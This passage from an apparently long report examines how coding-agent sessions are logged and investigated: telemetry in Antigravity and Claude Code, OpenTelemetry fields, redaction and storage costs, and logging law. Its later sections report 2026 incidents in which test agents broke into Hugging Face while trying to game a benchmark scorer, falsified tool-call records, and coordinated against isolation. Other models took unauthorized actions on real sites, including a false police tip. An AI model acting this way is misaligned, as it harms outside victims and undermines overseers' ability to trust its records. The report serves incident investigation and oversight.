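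Hooks may not work at all in Antigravity's code editor or desktop app. In *Do Antigravity IDE / 2.0 actually execute plugin hooks*, Ryujin reported in August 2026 that a hook never ran in the editor. Another user in the thread installed a test hook in every documented location. It ran on every tool call in the command-line program but never in the editor or the desktop app. The same user pointed to a July blog post that seems to show hooks running in the editor, so some unreleased version may support them.

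Google may hold a copy of a session as well. Under Antigravity's terms, Google records users' interactions, and users can ask it to delete them. In *Data privacy for commercial use*, a developer, j1251, asked how to protect commercial code, and a reply on Google's behalf said that turning off telemetry stops the collection of interaction data used to improve the service. A careful user might therefore leave Google without a useful copy of the session.

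Companies may now have more records. *Google adds Antigravity to Gemini Enterprise subscriptions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on 21 August that the package included audit functions and budget controls.

The other changes are meant to prevent accidents. DeepakNess, a blogger, quotes documentation for a sandbox that limits what terminal commands can reach. It was off by default and at first available only on macOS, so it wouldn't have protected a Windows user like Tassos. In June 2026, according to NewReleases' *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.0.9*, Google tightened Antigravity CLI's checks of user permissions for PowerShell scripts and commands the tool couldn't parse. This may prevent some accidents involving quotation marks, but the release note doesn't link the change to any.

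### Claude Code

Claude Code already kept local transcripts and offered optional telemetry before the deletions of late 2025. The main changes since then are in how detailed the telemetry is and who controls it.

Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes telemetry as off until someone enables it. Even then, the telemetry omits the text of prompts, commands and outputs unless the user or an administrator turns on further settings. A company that enables only the basic option could learn that the agent used its shell at 14:02 and that the call succeeded, but not that the command was `rm -rf ~/`.

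When the setting for tool details is on, the log includes the full command. It also shows whether permission came from a configuration setting, a hook, or the user's temporary or permanent approval. In Wolak's case, the log could have shown whether he approved the destructive command himself or an earlier rule allowed it. Anthropic also offers traces, still being tested, that measure how long the software waited for a permission decision. An approval after half a second would suggest that the user hadn't read the prompt, but neither the log nor the traces include what the user saw on the screen.

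The documented fields record success or failure and a category of error, but not an exit code. The trace can include a command's output only if the call succeeds. Wolak's command printed thousands of "Permission denied" messages, so it probably returned an error, and the trace would have left out its output. The separate event log would have included the error message if tool details were on.

Claude Code can also record each request it sends to the model, which is the closest thing to a copy of the context window. An administrator must choose between two forms. One puts the request in the exported log but by default cuts it off at 60 kilobytes, which a long session can easily exceed. The other saves the full request as a file and exports only the file's location. The agent can delete that file if it is on the user's disk. Both forms leave out the model's extended reasoning from earlier turns.

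Administrators can lock the setting for which server receives the logs, so that developers can't redirect them. Before version 2.1.217, a developer's own setting could still send some of the data elsewhere. A project's settings file can also turn off one kind of log, unless the administrator has locked that setting too. An agent that edits the file could therefore turn off that kind of log for a later session, by accident or because of a prompt injection.

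The exported records share identifiers with the local transcript, so an investigator can compare the two for missing entries. Anthropic warns that the transcript's format can change with any release. It also warns that when several people use Claude through a shared channel, the user fields don't identify who made a request. Its manual gives version numbers rather than dates for most of these changes and doesn't link them to accidents.

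### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry defines common formats so that a company can collect data from many programs in one place. A trace records the steps in a piece of work. Each step is called a span and has a start time, an end time and named fields. For AI tools, the project has agreed on names for these fields, which it calls semantic conventions.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes how to record calls to a model. It requires two fields, the type of operation and the provider. Software should also add the conversation's identifier, the requested model and the type of any error, when available or applicable. The conventions recommend recording which model replied, since it can differ from the one requested, and the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process).

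Four further fields hold the text of the messages sent to the model, its replies, its standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools. Software leaves these fields out unless someone asks for them. OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal or other sensitive information.

The conventions still have the status "Development", so the names can change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so an investigator who searches old logs for the new name will find nothing. Release 1.38 added details of tool calls. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI systems, notes that the conventions have since moved to their own repository but remain in development. OpenTelemetry also says existing software should not switch to newer versions of the conventions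 by default, so two tools on the same computer may use different names.

### A record of one deletion

If the photo shop's agent followed the conventions and text capture was on, the record of its `rm` command might look like this:

```
name                          execute_tool shell
start time                    2026-11-12T14:02:07.310Z
end time                      2026-11-12T14:02:07.395Z
gen_ai.operation.name         execute_tool
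gen_ai.tool.name              shell
gen_ai.tool.call.id           call_2
gen_ai.conversation.id        photo-shop-41
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments    {"command": "rm -rf cache/*"}
gen_ai.tool.call.result       ""
```

The last two fields are optional. Without them, the record would be much less useful.

| Question | Default fields only | With the two optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| What command ran? | Some shell command | `rm -rf cache/*` |
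| What did it return? | No error | No error and no output |
| What had the agent been shown? | Not recorded | Not in this record, but possibly in the one for the model call before it |
| Who or what permitted it? | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| What did it damage? | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Why did the agent choose it? | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Even the command is incomplete, because `cache/*` refers to a folder inside the current one and the record doesn't include the current folder. If the shop had a test copy with its own `cache` folder, an investigator couldn't tell which of the two folders the agent had emptied.

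The exit code is missing too. OpenTelemetry's separate conventions for command-line programs have a field for it, `process.exit.code`, which a coding tool could add. The shop could also use Claude Code's own fields to answer the question about permission. To work out what was lost, it would still need a backup or a list of the folder's contents from just before the deletion.

### Reasons to record less

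A full transcript of a coding session can be dangerous to keep. It contains private source code and sometimes customers' data. It can also contain passwords, because agents often run commands that print a program's settings. Replit warns users not to paste their database's connection details, which include the password, into a chat or a support ticket. If an agent prints those details, the password goes into the transcript. A company that collects every developer's transcripts on one server therefore creates an attractive target for thieves.

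Session records can also be expensive to store and hard to search. Storage is especially expensive if a company keeps every request to the model, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Suppose a session has 59 steps, the median number of actions in the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and each step adds 5 kilobytes of text. The transcript comes to 59 × 5 = 295 kilobytes, while the requests together come to 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 59) = 8,850 kilobytes, or 30 times as much. A storage system that saves repeated text only once can avoid most of this cost. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry stopped recording each message as a separate event partly because long conversations produced so many events that people struggled to search them.

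The simplest remedy is to shorten the text. Claude Code's event log truncates any tool argument longer than 512 characters, which is enough for most deletion commands but not for a long script. The traces cut a command's output at 60 kilobytes by default. In the June 2026 Cursor accident, the database held about 95 kilobytes of output, so a 60-kilobyte limit would have removed more than a third. The first few lines would still have shown that the paths began with a bare backslash, but a list of everything the command failed to delete would have been incomplete.

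Redaction removes the sensitive parts of a log and keeps the rest. Software can look for text shaped like a password, but it will miss some passwords and remove some harmless text. Removing all command arguments protects privacy better but makes the log much less useful to investigators. If the log contains only `rm -rf [removed]`, they can't tell whether the argument was `cache/*` or the far more destructive `cache /*`.

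A company can also store a hash of the command's text, which is a short code computed from it. The hash doesn't reveal the command, but an investigator who suspects one of two commands can hash both and see which matches. This fails if the investigator doesn't think of the right command, or if the text contains something unpredictable, such as the time. The same method lets a thief test guesses at a short password, unless the company computes the hashes with a secret key.

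If each record also includes the hash of the one before it, anyone can detect a changed or missing record in the middle. To detect records missing from the end, the company needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. Hashes can't recover the lost text in either case.

The best protection against an agent that deletes its own transcript is storage it can't alter, such as a server that accepts new records but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. Records can still be lost before they reach the server. Claude Code sends its event logs every five seconds by default, so a command that crashes the computer can destroy the last few seconds of evidence. An agent that can read the server's login details might also send false records. And the server will keep any passwords logged by mistake.

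I think a reasonable compromise for most companies would be to log the exact command, working folder, exit code and source of permission for every shell command, and to keep these records on a separate server for a year. Prompts and full outputs could go to a more restricted store and expire after a month or two. Commands sometimes contain passwords, so the long-lived log would still need some redaction. But it would be small, and it would be enough to establish what ran and who permitted it.

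### What the law requires

No law in force in late 2026 appears to require a general-purpose coding agent to keep a log of its sessions. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, and the companies that supply or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The high-risk category covers AI for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products or in critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent isn't in this category. If a company uses one to write AI hiring software, the logging duty applies to the software, not to the session in which the agent wrote it. An agent that helps run a water supply's safety systems might be covered.

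Those duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, and California has had an incident-reporting law for large AI developers since January 2026. Both laws are aimed at much graver harm than a deleted project folder, and neither requires coding tools to save their commands.

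Older laws can require companies to log activity in the systems that an agent uses. In the United States, for example, health-care companies must record activity in systems that hold electronic patient records, whether a person or a program causes it. If a coding agent deleted patient records, the database should therefore have a trace of the deletion, but the law doesn't require the company to keep the prompt or the model's context. European data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data, which can include the names and messages in a transcript.

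A company in the United States that expects a lawsuit after an accident generally has to preserve relevant evidence. If the company acts in time, this duty could save transcripts that would otherwise be deleted automatically after 30 days. It wouldn't require the company to create records that its tools had never made.

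## Two 2026 investigations that had fuller records

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and Claude models at Anthropic took unintended actions on real websites. Both companies had stored the agents' transcripts, so investigators could learn far more than anyone outside the vendors had learned about the 2025 accidents, including some of the agents' reasons for what they did. But the transcripts did little to help people notice the incidents sooner.

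### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, gained access to parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model had carried out the attack.

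A detailed timeline followed on 27 July. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face's staff had retrieved the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents were using as a base, and they compared these with the company's own platform logs. Few of the 2025 investigators could make such a comparison. The staff concluded that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark.

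Some of the evidence was encoded. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords and keys that staff recovered after decoding the text, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a company blog post. Commercial AI models refused to help with the analysis because it involved real attack code, so the staff ran an open-weight model on their own servers.

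The action log also had limits that more decoding couldn't remove. The summary describes the work of "the agent", although OpenAI's records later showed that hundreds of agents had taken part. Hugging Face also had to infer the motive. Its staff said they believed the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions.

### What METR could examine

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited written reasoning. It also gave them a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 agents had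 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators could measure how complete the transcripts were because the message board was a separate record of the same agents. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 randomly sampled board messages, 15 concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to agents whose transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

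OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and identified the likely author of six more. They concluded that they now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without this test, they might have assumed that the first set of transcripts covered most of that activity.

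Some of the activity was missing because an agent's working environment had reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and removed the latest part of its transcript, much as Replit's rollback discarded the conversation after a checkpoint. One agent later found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions either. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated them from command outputs that happened to include the time. When they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds. In stretches with few known times, an estimate could be off by hours.

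A more serious problem was that agents had deliberately falsified some tool calls. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained a call where the recorded command or output didn't match what had happened. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer, not a human investigator. Even so, a transcript stored where an agent can't edit it can still be false if the agent can interfere with the software that reports its actions.

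### How much they established about motive

Wijk and colleagues had the models' written reasoning, so they could test Hugging Face's explanation. They had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in how the benchmark's scorer worked and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 showed both. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

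The investigators concluded that learning about the scorer was probably the stronger motive, but OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions in a technical report published the same day. Most of the agents had expressed both interests, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis, and the 60–30 split is too uncertain to settle it. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

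GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying, and it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis for the investigators and made errors that they didn't notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators had little choice but to use it, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

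The reasoning showed why many agents kept looking for information about the scorer, which a log of actions couldn't have shown. Their tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and they already knew a way to produce the right answers, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version didn't make.

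Research described earlier has found that written reasoning can omit what influenced a model, so a rerun would have been a useful further test. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rerun the main model, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They also didn't learn why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. The agreed scope didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

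Anthropic was able to run such a test after a different set of incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that several Anthropic models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. To check whether they acted this way because they believed the targets weren't real, Anthropic changed one transcript to make it clearer that the situation wasn't a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, so that belief can't fully explain its behaviour in that session. Anthropic also published the transcript, so outsiders can examine the evidence.

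### Records that nobody read in time

OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before the break-in. According to OpenAI, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an internal software repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, the company took the repository offline and fixed some of its weaknesses, but the managers responsible for incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

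The agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. On 17 July, after reading about the intrusion, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, after a new alert had led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. Throughout this time, OpenAI had transcripts in which the agents discussed the attack. It later ran the automatic review system from its products on some of those transcripts and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

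Hugging Face noticed sooner, and its staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its security tools had produced warnings earlier in the attack, but according to noze, nothing had combined them or ranked them as urgent enough.

The delay was longer in one of the cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its review found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". That figure doesn't separate the time Anthropic took to find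 the tip from the time it took to tell the police.

Companies usually find such cases by scanning stored transcripts with software and having people read the ones it flags. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs this way before its July disclosure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search for models that had reached the open internet.

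Even a very accurate scan leaves a lot for people to read. If software wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, a search of 481 million would produce 48,100 false alarms. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. A stricter filter would reduce the work but miss more real cases.

A scan also finds only the kind of problem it was designed to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that searched transcripts for models escaping their test environments or exploiting mistakes in how staff had set those environments up. A model that has permission to use the web and enters false statements in a public form may do neither. The transcript would show the submission, but someone would have to think of looking for false statements to strangers.

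An unread transcript may contain every answer an investigator needs, so it differs from a reconstruction gap. But until someone reads it, nobody knows there is an incident to investigate. The people affected can't correct the damage, the model may repeat the action, and other evidence expires. If Anthropic had kept this transcript for only 30 days, the default for Claude Code on a user's computer, it would have been deleted before the end of a two-month delay.

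Anthropic has since added a check that runs during tests, blocks escape attempts and actions by models that have unexpectedly gained internet access, and alerts a person. After the October review, the company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That prevents a repeat of the false tip in those tests but doesn't help with agents whose ordinary work requires the web.

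### Comparison with 2025

| Case | Record of the agent's actions | Who investigated | When someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Screenshots, mostly of later messages | The user and reporters; Replit privately | Probably within a day |
| Gemini CLI | A copy of the terminal session | The user and forum readers | During the session |
| Amazon Q | Public commits and event logs, which covered the attacker but not the agent | Bargury from outside; AWS privately | About five days after the malicious commit |
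| Antigravity | The agent's later messages and a video | The user; Google privately | During the session |
| Kiro | None made public | Amazon privately | Not published |
| OpenAI's agents | Transcripts with reasoning, covering over 90% of message-board activity | METR and Redwood at OpenAI; Hugging Face; OpenAI | Within about two days at Hugging Face; nine days at OpenAI |
| Claude's false tip | A stored transcript | Anthropic | About two months, including the time to report it |

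Better action records would have resolved several open questions about the 2025 accidents, such as when Replit's agent ran its push and exactly what command the Antigravity agent wrote. Transcripts like OpenAI's, though, would have given only an estimate of when the push ran.

The fuller records didn't lead to faster detection. Lemkin, Gupta and Tassos noticed quickly because they were using the agent and the apparent loss was their own. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic affected other people, who couldn't see the transcripts. The companies held the transcripts but suffered no obvious loss. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed a week before OpenAI did.

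In 2025, outside investigators such as Bargury had no access to the vendors' logs, though they could publish whatever they found. METR and Redwood accepted restrictions in return for access. OpenAI set the range of dates, agreed the seven questions with them and could remove any non-public information from their report. It allowed them to quote thirty passages of raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and they state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgments about wording and redactions.

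This is still much more independent than Amazon's private investigation of the Kiro outage or Anthropic's review of its own models. Hugging Face had an independent source of evidence, but it was also the victim, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to its timeline. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

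A private user can't expect an investigation like METR's. An AI company runs its tests on its own servers and can store every transcript away from the agent, whereas a coding agent on a laptop may delete its transcript along with everything else. METR and Redwood also used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, far more than the loss of most project folders would justify. But most of the 2025 accidents involved one agent and a handful of commands, so someone with the relevant lines of the transcript could have read them in minutes, without an AI model to summarize them.
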